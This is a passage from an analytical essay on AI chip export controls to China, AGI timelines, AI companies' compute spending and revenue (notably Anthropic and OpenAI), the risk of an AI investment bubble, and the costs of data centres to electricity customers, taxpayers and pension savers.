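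China's debate over whether to buy Nvidia's H200 is useful here because each side has had to explain how American chips would affect the domestic industry. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach review this debate in Chinese official media and commentary. Those in favour say that China has the engineers and the applications but lacks computing power, so its companies train models more slowly and can't deploy them as widely. Those against fear that Washington could cut off supplies again, as it did with the H20. They also suspect that the chips contain hidden means of surveillance or remote shutdown, which Nvidia denies. They further object that imports would take sales away from Chinese chipmakers and that Nvidia's CUDA software would tie developers to American hardware.

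Huang and Sacks have cited the dependence on American software as a reason to sell. American supporters of sales and Chinese opponents of purchases therefore largely agree about how sales would affect Huawei. Their agreement makes the predicted effect more credible, but it also explains why Beijing won't allow unrestricted purchases. In July 2026, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). They also considered requiring companies to buy some domestic chips with every H200 order.

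Beijing admits American chips where China's own are weakest and keeps the rest of the market for Huawei. For Washington this is close to the worst way to sell chips, because the sales improve Chinese models without taking many customers from Chinese chipmakers. Beijing might relent, since an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China now costs about three times what it did a year ago. But its behaviour so far suggests that lifting the controls wouldn't undo their effects. Someone who expects AGI late can therefore reasonably conclude that the 2022 controls were a mistake and still doubt that lifting them now would help much.

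### The Brookings argument and its premise

The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) bases chip policy on when superintelligence is expected. If superintelligence were close and only America had the chips to build it, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If it isn't close, strict controls shut American companies out of the largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace American ones. The commentary therefore supports licensed H200 sales.

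Jake Sullivan, who called the H200 decision "nuts", accepts much of this reasoning. He and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that many decisions about the controls depend on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or reaches a long plateau. They expected China to be racing at full speed and wanted controls as tight as the government could enforce. So people on opposite sides of the H200 decision agree that the case for the strictest controls is weaker the further away superintelligence is.

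That conditional claim seems right, but it applies only to the strictest controls. Brookings itself describes the volume limit and customer checks on H200 sales without objecting to them. To justify removing all controls, one would also have to show that today's AI gives no good reason for any of them.

The commentary's premise, that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and language models have become hard to tell apart, has held up much less well. AI kept improving. Later in 2026, METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and Mythos alarmed an administration that had dismissed worries about safety. Even the data on real work, which gave more reason for scepticism, showed AI completing longer tasks.

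AI could progress steadily for twenty years without reaching superintelligence, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still give a median of 2050 for AGI. Someone who accepts their forecast can use the Brookings conditional without claiming that AI has stalled. Steady progress also differs from both futures that Sullivan and Feldman describe. Under steady progress, a country that is a year behind is always at some disadvantage, but no particular year decides the contest. Keeping China a year behind then justifies moderate sacrifices every year, but not unlimited ones.

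### Allies and the risk of war over Taiwan

Allies bear some of the costs of American controls, especially those on chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML made 29% of its 2023 sales in China, according to ICLE. The Dutch government also disagreed with Washington about where to set the technical threshold. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, has argued that the United States doesn't legally need allied consent, because it can threaten any company that uses American technology with large fines. He thinks the machines are too complex for foreign companies to remove the American parts. This is more plausible over two years than over ten, and each use of the threat gives those companies another reason to try to remove them.

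Controls on third countries carry a similar risk. A later Brookings commentary warns that extending chip controls to them would accomplish little except isolating American companies from the world market. Those countries have few alternatives now because Huawei has no chips to spare for large exports, but they may have more alternatives by the mid-2030s.

A war over Taiwan is potentially a much larger cost. Thompson argues that as long as China needs TSMC's chips, it has a strong incentive to leave the island alone. ICLE describes two ways controls could weaken that incentive. Chinese companies that can't buy from TSMC lose less if a war destroys its factories. And once China has built good factories of its own, it may be impossible to restore its dependence on TSMC. Meanwhile, America's AI industry still relies on Taiwan, so a war would hurt the United States more than it would hurt China.

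Even a small increase in the probability of war could matter more than Nvidia's lost sales. Suppose, for illustration, that a war would cost $5 trillion and that the controls raise its probability over ten years by one percentage point. The added expected cost is $50 billion, as much as Huang's estimate for the whole Chinese market.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Chinese companies still depend on TSMC to some extent, since it makes Nvidia's chips and they have just ordered millions of Nvidia cards. Thompson himself mentions that China's deep economic ties with Taiwan and the United States also restrain Beijing. He thinks the military balance already clearly favours China, and more chips could tilt it further. Michael Horowitz, another of the Council on Foreign Relations experts, notes that many American military leaders believe Xi Jinping wants the capacity to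 invade Taiwan by 2027. He also cites research showing that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips. Selling China those chips might therefore make an invasion easier to carry out, even if it also made one more damaging to China's economy.

Thompson's remedy also needs Beijing's cooperation. He expected Huawei to use TSMC again if allowed. It might, but Beijing is leaving H200s in Hong Kong warehouses and is unlikely to let its leading chip designer depend on Taiwan. The risk to Taiwan still counts against the controls, but it is therefore a weaker reason for ending them now than it was for not imposing them.

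Thompson's other warning about Taiwan applies mainly if AI advances quickly. China has been able to wait because its relative strength grows every year. If China expected the United States to develop decisive military AI while China was cut off from chips, it would have a reason to attack Taiwan sooner. Late AGI reduces this danger, but it also leaves more time for China's dependence on Taiwan to disappear.

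### Reasons for controls that don't need AGI

According to a summary on PKM Wiki (2026), the blogger thezvi argued in April that controls would be justified even if AGI is not near, because existing models matter for cyberattacks, military power and industry. This is an important reply to Brookings, but each use requires a different amount of computing power and so justifies a different kind of control.

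Military use justifies refusing to sell to China's armed forces and their suppliers, and checking other buyers carefully. It doesn't by itself justify a ban on all sales. An army may need only a few thousand chips to guide drones or sort satellite images, and a general ban wouldn't reliably stop quantities that small, since smugglers have reportedly brought in tens of thousands. The case for a stricter rule is that Beijing could take over private data centres in a crisis. For anyone who expects that, the total number of chips in the country matters, whoever owns them, and a limit on volume makes sense.

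Cyber operations give a stronger reason for withholding the best chips. As Mythos showed, defenders can need a few months' lead to repair their software. That need may return with each generation of models, whether or not AGI is near. It would justify banning sales of the newest chips and restricting remote access to large clusters of them. Some limit on older chips would also make sense, because a company can combine large numbers of them to train an advanced model. But the case for these controls weakens as Chinese chips improve, and it would largely disappear if Chinese models caught up despite them.

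Concern about surveillance justifies very little beyond refusing to supply chips to the Chinese police and the companies that work for them. Recognising faces and searching messages don't require the best chips, and IDC reports that Chinese government agencies are already adopting domestic processors. Refusing to sell to these buyers would keep American companies from contributing to the abuse, but it probably wouldn't prevent much of it.

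How many copies of present models a country can run depends on its total computing power. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom ICLE quotes, considers limiting that number a large part of what successful controls would achieve. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026, and said China might use some of the larger supply to build data centres abroad that compete with American companies. A control meant to limit total computing power would have to cover older chips as well as new ones, so it would cost Nvidia the most sales and give Huawei the most protection from competition.

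Much of what China would do with those copies is also harmless. If AGI is far off, a Chinese company that uses AI to run its warehouses better is mainly a commercial competitor, and its foreign customers benefit from lower prices. This reason supports a cap that could rise as Chinese production grows, rather than a ban.

On a long timeline, the January 2026 policy of licensing a limited number of H200s is easier to defend than either a complete ban or free sale, provided the newest chips remain off limits. Controls on chipmaking machines also look better than on a short timeline, because they have time to work. They slow Huawei down without giving it Nvidia's customers. Thompson accepts that they carry a similar risk, because they give Chinese machine makers a protected market too, but he would tighten them anyway. Shanghai Micro Electronics' dry machines are far behind EUV, which suggests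 that this risk will take longer to materialise than the one from banning chips.

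## How a data-centre investment depends on when AGI and its revenue arrive

Chip export controls can still do some good if AGI arrives a year or two later than their supporters expected, but a company that has bought computing power for the earlier date may go bankrupt in the meantime. Building or reserving a large data centre takes one to two years, so an AI company has to decide now how much computing power it will pay for in 2028. Its contracts fix the bill in advance, but its revenue will depend on how good AI is by then and how much customers use it.

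### Amodei's reason for not buying more compute

Dario Amodei expects what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. In February 2026, Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if he believed that. Amodei answered that he was much surer of the technology than of the revenue. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the technical milestone by one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). If AI invented a new drug, for example, the developer would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it approved before selling it.

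Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annualised rate of about $10 billion (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year). At that pace it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. But Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

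This example is slightly exaggerated because the company spends all of its forecast revenue on compute. A buyer with a reasonable margin could survive revenue 20% below forecast. A year's delay is much worse if the company expected to grow quickly. If revenue grows by a factor of g each year, a one-year delay leaves the company with 1/g of the revenue it expected. That is 83% for a company growing 20% a year, but only 10% for one growing tenfold.

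Amodei also explained why he hadn't committed to buying $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027. He said the industry couldn't produce that much, and that the buyer would go bankrupt if the "country of geniuses" arrived in mid-2028 instead. Most forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, are too imprecise to rule out a one-year error, so someone could be confident that AGI will arrive before 2030 and still not know which year to buy compute for.

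Patel objected that Amodei's caution would also make sense for someone who thought AI was ten years from earning trillions, and he was right that Anthropic's purchases are weak evidence of its chief executive's timeline. Amodei replied that the whole industry was buying on the scale Patel had in mind. By his rough figures, it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and would triple that each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. Amodei found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching the trillions before 2030.

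### What a one-year delay costs

Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue in 2026 signs a five-year contract for compute starting in 2028. If demand for its products grows tenfold a year, customers will want to spend $1,000 billion on them in 2028. If that growth starts a year late, demand in 2028 will be $100 billion, and if demand grows only fivefold a year, it will be $250 billion. Suppose also that each dollar spent on compute can support at most $2 of revenue, which is close to Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows the company's 2028 revenue minus its compute bill, ignoring all other costs.

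| Yearly compute bill | Tenfold growth | Tenfold growth, one year late | Fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | +$400 billion | −$500 billion | −$350 billion |
| $80 billion | +$80 billion | +$20 billion | +$80 billion |

With the larger contract, a one-year delay leaves the company $500 billion short. The contract would become profitable in 2029, when revenue would reach $1,000 billion, but the company would first have to borrow $500 billion just after its forecast had proved wrong. A company that can't borrow the money it needs can go bankrupt even if it is right about where AI is heading.

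The smaller contract is safe in all three cases, but it can support only $160 billion of revenue. If demand arrives on time, the company has to turn away $840 billion of business, some of which will go to its rivals.

Compared with the smaller contract, the larger one gains $320 billion in 2028 if tenfold growth comes on time and loses $520 billion if it comes a year late. To break even, the probability of on-time growth must be 520/(320 + 520), or 62%. That threshold is higher if bankruptcy would also deprive the company of profits in later years. The buyer therefore has to be fairly sure of the exact year, but Amodei told Patel he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

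### Chips lose value while they wait

AI chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. A chip with a useful life of five years loses 20% of that life if it stands idle for one year. The share of revenue lost is usually larger if the idle year comes first, when the chip can earn the most rent. If that rent falls by 30% a year, five years bring in about 2.8 times the first year's rent, so missing the first year loses about 36% of the total.

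Buildings and grid connections that last twenty years lose only 5% of their useful life in an idle year. The loss on a whole investment therefore depends on its mix of assets, and Microsoft's mix is shifting towards chips. The company's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that about 75% of capital spending was going into short-lived assets such as processors, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). If the short-lived assets last five years and the rest last twenty, Microsoft would now lose about 16% of an investment's use in an idle year, compared with 12.5% under the earlier mix.

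When an AI company has more chips than its paying customers need, it can usually use the spare ones for research. Amodei pointed out that a company that overestimates demand ends up with all the research compute it could want. The extra research may help it build a better model sooner, but it doesn't bring in money to pay this year's bills.

### In 2026 Anthropic bought too little

In February 2026, Amodei thought Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth, but not for another full tenfold rise in revenue. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. Instead, revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Spending on compute rose less than fourfold over the same period, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion.

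In the prospectus for its first public share sale, Anthropic said it had bought computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that demand had consistently exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company also reported that its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. When it ran short, it rented extra compute at short notice, which usually costs more.

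The immediate result was an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Amodei had told Patel that companies in this industry make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. In his simplified model, a company spends $100 billion on compute and uses half of that compute to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, serving customers takes compute away from research and profit rises, while lower demand leaves more compute for research and reduces or eliminates the profit.

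Anthropic's compute shortage was partly a choice. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute in the first half to serve customers, and at least 66% for training, research and internal use. The company could have served more customers by doing less research, but it evidently thought better models were worth more than the extra sales.

It then bought compute quickly. In May its contract with SpaceX was worth up to $45 billion through May 2029, at $1.25 billion a month, according to the investment firm InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. By October the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity.

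Demand could still weaken before all this capacity arrives. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a strong new model from OpenAI and to users' dislike of several Anthropic models.

Anthropic lost sales because it bought too little capacity, but it could still raise money to buy more. In November it raised $107.3 billion from its share sale and a private placement. A company that had bought far too much would have had to ask investors to pay for unused capacity. This difference is the best argument for Amodei's approach, though one year in which demand beat the forecast isn't enough evidence that he chose the right amount.

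### Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's

In early 2026, Anthropic reportedly planned at least 10 gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, while OpenAI had announced deals for more than 30, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026). Amodei said that some other companies didn't seem to have "written down the spreadsheet", which The Decoder took as a jab at OpenAI.

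By November Anthropic's total was as large as OpenAI's. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI told investors in February that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute, and a July presentation raised that to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The Wall Street Journal has since put the figure at around $750 billion through the end of the decade, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile article about OpenAI's finances.

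OpenAI still seems to be taking the larger risk relative to its revenue. Some of Anthropic's contracts run until 2036, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity, about 1.5 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. If OpenAI spends $750 billion over the four or five years to 2030, that is $150–190 billion a year, or three to four times its current annualised revenue. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure is a projection that may include compute it hasn't yet contracted for.

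Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers are much stricter than those with its customers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that 70% of its $630 billion in infrastructure deals can't be cancelled. The main exception is the SpaceX contract, which Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That gives Anthropic some flexibility, but if it left, SpaceX would have to find another user for the chips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

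A bad year in 2027 probably wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and only $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. With the money it raised in November, it has about $239 billion, enough to pay $103 billion a year for more than two years if it had no revenue and no other costs. The danger is a slump that lasts until most of the contracts are in force.

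### How companies are paying for the build-out

The companies that own most of the data centres are much richer, but three of them, taken together, have also begun to spend more cash than their operations bring in. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses the accounts and forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to show that their combined capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of $36.4 billion. A year later the figure was negative, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

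The largest cloud companies are borrowing because their capital spending exceeds what their operations bring in. The Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that this spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

Some borrowing may not appear on the AI companies' balance sheets. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion deal in which a separate company would borrow money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders would rely partly on the chips' resale value, so Broadcom, which supplies the chips, would support that value. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed.

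OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so most of its figures come from investor presentations and unnamed sources. Reports of its third-quarter loss differ. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a report of $10.9 billion, while *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times' figure of $13.5 billion. The cash-burn estimate below comes from *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026). Cash burn is the amount by which cash spending exceeds cash income.

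| Item | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, third quarter of 2026 | Over $210 billion | Company accounts, added up by Fitzgerald |
| The same four companies' yearly forecasts | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts; Microsoft's appears to cover the year to June 2027 |
| Free cash flow, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, third quarter | −$45.2 billion | Company accounts, added up by the Financial Times |
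| Bonds issued by those four and Oracle, January to September | $218 billion | Press report |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's operating loss, third quarter | $567 million | Company filing |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter | About $10 billion | Press reports of an investor presentation |
| OpenAI's operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion | Conflicting press reports |
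| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November | About $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed sources |

A figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue was circulating in September, but the company later put it at about $50 billion and attributed the difference to its partners' gross revenue. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, also gave a figure of roughly $50 billion for the end of September, so the lower figure has some public support. If the November figure is right, OpenAI's revenue didn't grow for two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target.

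### How much would ordinary demand justify?

Data centres can pay for themselves without AGI if enough people pay for existing AI. Suppose four companies, including Meta, invest $730 billion in a year, with 75% going to equipment that lasts five years and the rest to assets that last twenty. To earn a 10% return, they need about $166 billion a year after electricity and staff costs. Excluding Meta, which mainly uses its data centres for its own products, the companies need about $134 billion a year.

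Their cloud businesses are growing at roughly this rate. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua. The Israeli site ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Google's rose 103% to $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion. Their combined quarterly revenue was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. If running costs take a third of that, $105 billion is left, nearly four-fifths of what the three companies need. Some of the growth had nothing to do with AI, but much of the equipment bought in 2026 isn't earning anything yet.

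Part of this demand depends on investors' hopes, because AI companies rent compute with money they have raised. Anthropic's yearly compute bill grew by about $13 billion, less than a tenth of the increase in cloud revenue. OpenAI is a bigger concern because it expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. If investors stopped covering that shortfall, OpenAI's suppliers would lose some of the demand they are building for.

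Selling access to existing models seems profitable. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. But most of its compute goes into developing better models, and it would lose customers to rivals if it stopped developing them, whether or not anyone expected AGI.

So ordinary demand could justify most of the 2026 build-out if it keeps growing. The plans for 2027 would need considerably more revenue, because on the same assumptions $1,163 billion of investment would have to bring in about $264 billion a year. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Revenue could grow that fast without AGI. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass $103 billion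 a year within two quarters.

For most of these investments, the date of AGI therefore matters less than whether revenue keeps growing. A data centre built in 2027 could still pay off if AGI doesn't come until 2040, as long as companies buy more AI every year until then. But if revenue stalls in 2027, the data centre could become a stranded asset, one that loses most of its value before it has paid for itself, even if AGI comes in 2029. Contracts on the scale that Patel proposed to Amodei are an exception, because only something close to AGI could produce enough revenue to pay for them in time.

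### Research on an AI bubble

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, review the evidence for a bubble as of May 2026 and propose a test for one. Their measure, "residual exuberance", is the logarithm of the ratio of an asset's price to its fundamental value, which is the cash it can be expected to produce, discounted for time and risk. They would look for residual exuberance that stays high and keeps rising, together with explosive price growth, extreme optimism and weak revenue. A high figure on its own doesn't prove there is a bubble, because the estimate of fundamental value may have left something out.

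Wang and Chen find that the evidence for a bubble varies across the industry. The largest listed suppliers of chips and cloud computing have high revenues and profits to support their share prices. The signs of a bubble are clearer among highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". This is a judgement based on existing evidence, and the price tests they propose would make it easier to check.

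Checking for a bubble by comparing a company's price with its fundamental value still requires a view on AGI timelines, because that value depends on when AI brings in revenue. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion if AGI comes soon and $100 billion otherwise. An investor who gives early AGI a 20% chance values the company at $180 billion, and one who gives it a 5% chance values it at $120 billion. At a price of $180 billion, the first investor sees no bubble, while the second thinks the company is 50% overpriced.

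In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga find that new data centres can produce enough revenue to match the investment in them, with fairly short payback periods, at current prices and rates of use. But prices and use would both fall if companies had built too much. In early December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips, which would lengthen the payback periods if they continue. The economists also warn that demand is uncertain and that equipment needs to be replaced often.

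An AI bubble wouldn't mean that AGI is far away. Investors in the late 1990s overpaid for many internet companies, but the internet still became central to the economy. Wang and Chen also cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that sharp rises in a whole industry's share prices made a crash more likely but didn't reliably lead to lower average returns.

### Why competitors may overbuild even if they see the risk

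Amodei expects AI to remain an industry of three or four large companies, and he thinks they can all make a profit. He compares it to Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which a few firms each decide how much to produce. In the simplest version, the price falls steadily as total output rises. Three independent firms then produce 50% more than would maximise their combined profit, because each ignores how its expansion lowers the price its rivals receive. Their combined profit is 25% below the maximum, but customers gain, and no firm goes bankrupt as long as all three have forecast demand correctly.

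The risk is greater when companies are also competing for shares of an uncertain market. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on the two companies rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after it released GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s. Each company might reasonably want enough compute for its best months. But if both build for 60% of the market, they will have built for 120% of it in total, and a sixth of their capacity will be idle even if the forecast for the whole market is right.

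Owners also have more to gain from a risky investment than the economy as a whole does. For example, an investment with equal chances of gaining $400 billion and losing $500 billion has an expected value of −$50 billion. If the owners have only $100 billion in the company, they can't lose more than that, so the investment's expected value to them is +$150 billion. Lenders and suppliers bear the rest of the loss, and some of it may reach taxpayers and electricity customers.

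Many suppliers profit from such customers' orders, so they have less reason to restrain them. In April Amazon committed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The chip suppliers AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia bought into Anthropic's $26 billion private placement. These deals give Anthropic more money for compute, but a supplier could lose a large customer and its investment at the same time.

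Companies that expect AGI also fear being left behind. When Amodei questioned whether $1 trillion a year of compute would be much more useful than $300 billion, Patel replied that it would be if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. As in the pre-emption model above, a company that believes this may keep spending even if it thinks everyone would be better off spending less.

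Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. This is plausible for OpenAI, which depends on new money from investors, but less so for Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft, whose other businesses could make up for several years of disappointing AI revenue. Their shareholders might still object. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after it reported negative free cash flow, slower search growth and plans to spend more than $300 billion in 2027.

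## What the public stands to lose from building too much or too little

When a company builds too many data centres, its shareholders lose first. Electricity customers, taxpayers and savers also have money at risk, usually not by choice. Some start paying before a data centre opens, because power plants and transmission lines take years to build and utilities have to plan them from forecasts.

### How data centres reach household electricity bills

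PJM runs the grid in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. Its customers pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, and an auction held in advance sets the price. The higher PJM's forecast of the peak, the more capacity it has to buy. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, according to Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*. For 2028/29 it was $325, and would have been $554.72 without a price cap.

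PJM's independent monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres, BTW Media reports. It bases this figure on an estimate of what the auctions would have cost without data centres. The charges cover June 2025 to May 2029, so customers have not yet paid most of the money. The $29.4 billion is about $440 over four years for each of the 67 million people PJM serves. Businesses pay part of that, and PJM (2026) notes that utilities with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price on all their power. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) includes an estimate that Maryland customers pay $168 to $216 more a year, mainly because of data centres.

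Data centres that don't exist yet account for much of this cost. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that the monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres expected to open in 2027 and 2028. Companies plan those centres because they expect AI revenue to grow, and in some cases because they expect AGI. An over-optimistic forecast therefore raises household bills even if the centres are never built. The high prices haven't brought in much new supply, and most of the money goes to plants that already existed. The July 2026 auction attracted about 525 megawatts of new resources, while PJM had just raised its demand forecast for the year the auction covered by about 2,000 megawatts.

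Customers also pay for new lines and substations. In *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, Kantra reports that Cornell University researchers estimated that data centres caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs on four American grids in 2025 and paid $3.12 billion of them, while other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion. Grid operators often divide such costs according to past consumption, so a data centre that hasn't opened yet is assigned no share. They also spread the costs across states, so people in Ohio help to pay for upgrades that serve data centres in Virginia.

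Other researchers find much smaller effects. A Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper, summarised in Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, covers 385 data centres and 42 utilities. It estimates that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total increase. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $20 more a year. However, the sample ends in 2025, and PJM's high capacity prices only took effect that June.

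*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the consultancy E3 for the industry's Data Center Coalition, found no historical evidence that data centres were driving up residential electricity costs. But it says that the risk of shifting costs to other customers "is not absent". Even the coalition's summary, *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026), attributes about half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data centres.

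A data centre can also lower other people's bills. A grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer that uses spare capacity pays part of them. Alabama Power has applied to cut its rates by $160 million in 2027 and gives data-centre revenue as the main reason, according to *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by the advocacy group Life:Powered. Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group modelled a 500-megawatt customer joining a 3-gigawatt utility and found that other customers' rates changed by between about −6% and +9%, as they explain in Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. The result depended on how much spare capacity the grid had, what the rules made the new customer pay, and whether it used as much power as it had promised, which is the factor AGI timelines affect most directly.

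### Tax breaks, public land and public loans

Tax exemptions cost the public money even if the data centre succeeds. Virginia's legislative auditor put the cost of the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. According to Kantra, the Cornell researchers estimated that each dollar of Virginia's incentives produced $2 of income for workers, compared with $180 in California. At Virginia's top income-tax rate of 5.75%, the state would collect less than 12 cents of that $2. Local property taxes can bring in much more, and some of the data centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. But others would have come anyway, and the state gave up tax revenue from them unnecessarily.

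Leasing out public land is a smaller risk, because the government still has the land if a tenant fails. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres and power plants. Faster permits cost the government little money, but they give officials less time to check whether a project would strain the local water supply or grid.

Loans expose taxpayers more directly. In November 2025 the department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The loan is probably fairly safe if AGI is late, because Microsoft has other businesses and PJM is short of electricity. A loan to a new company whose only customer was an AI developer would be much riskier.

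An unwritten government guarantee of AI companies' debts could cost more than any of these. In the same month, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. Bailouts are easiest to rule out before a crisis. A government that regarded AI companies as vital to national security might find it hard to let one fail, and lenders who expect a rescue will charge too little for the risk.

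### How losses could spread through lenders and pension funds

In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl agreed to finance a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds took 80% of the venture, while PIMCO and other bond investors lent most of the money. Meta can leave after four years, but it has guaranteed part of the campus's value if it does. Savers whose money is in those bonds therefore depend mainly on Meta and secondarily on the campus's resale value.

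The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Debt makes disappointing returns more dangerous because borrowers have to pay on fixed dates. If several borrowers failed at once, their lenders would all be selling similar chips and buildings, which would push down prices just when the lenders needed the money. Wang and Chen don't yet see anything like the household borrowing behind a housing bubble, but they think financial stability needs watching because borrowing is getting heavier and AI companies depend on one another's money.

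Pension funds would lose more through shares. In late 2025 seven large technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. If a pension fund had half its money in that index and those seven companies' shares fell by 40%, the fund would lose about 7% of its value. That would hurt a sound fund but not bankrupt it. The loss would be considerably worse if the shock also hit other shares and private loans.

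### What would be left after ten years

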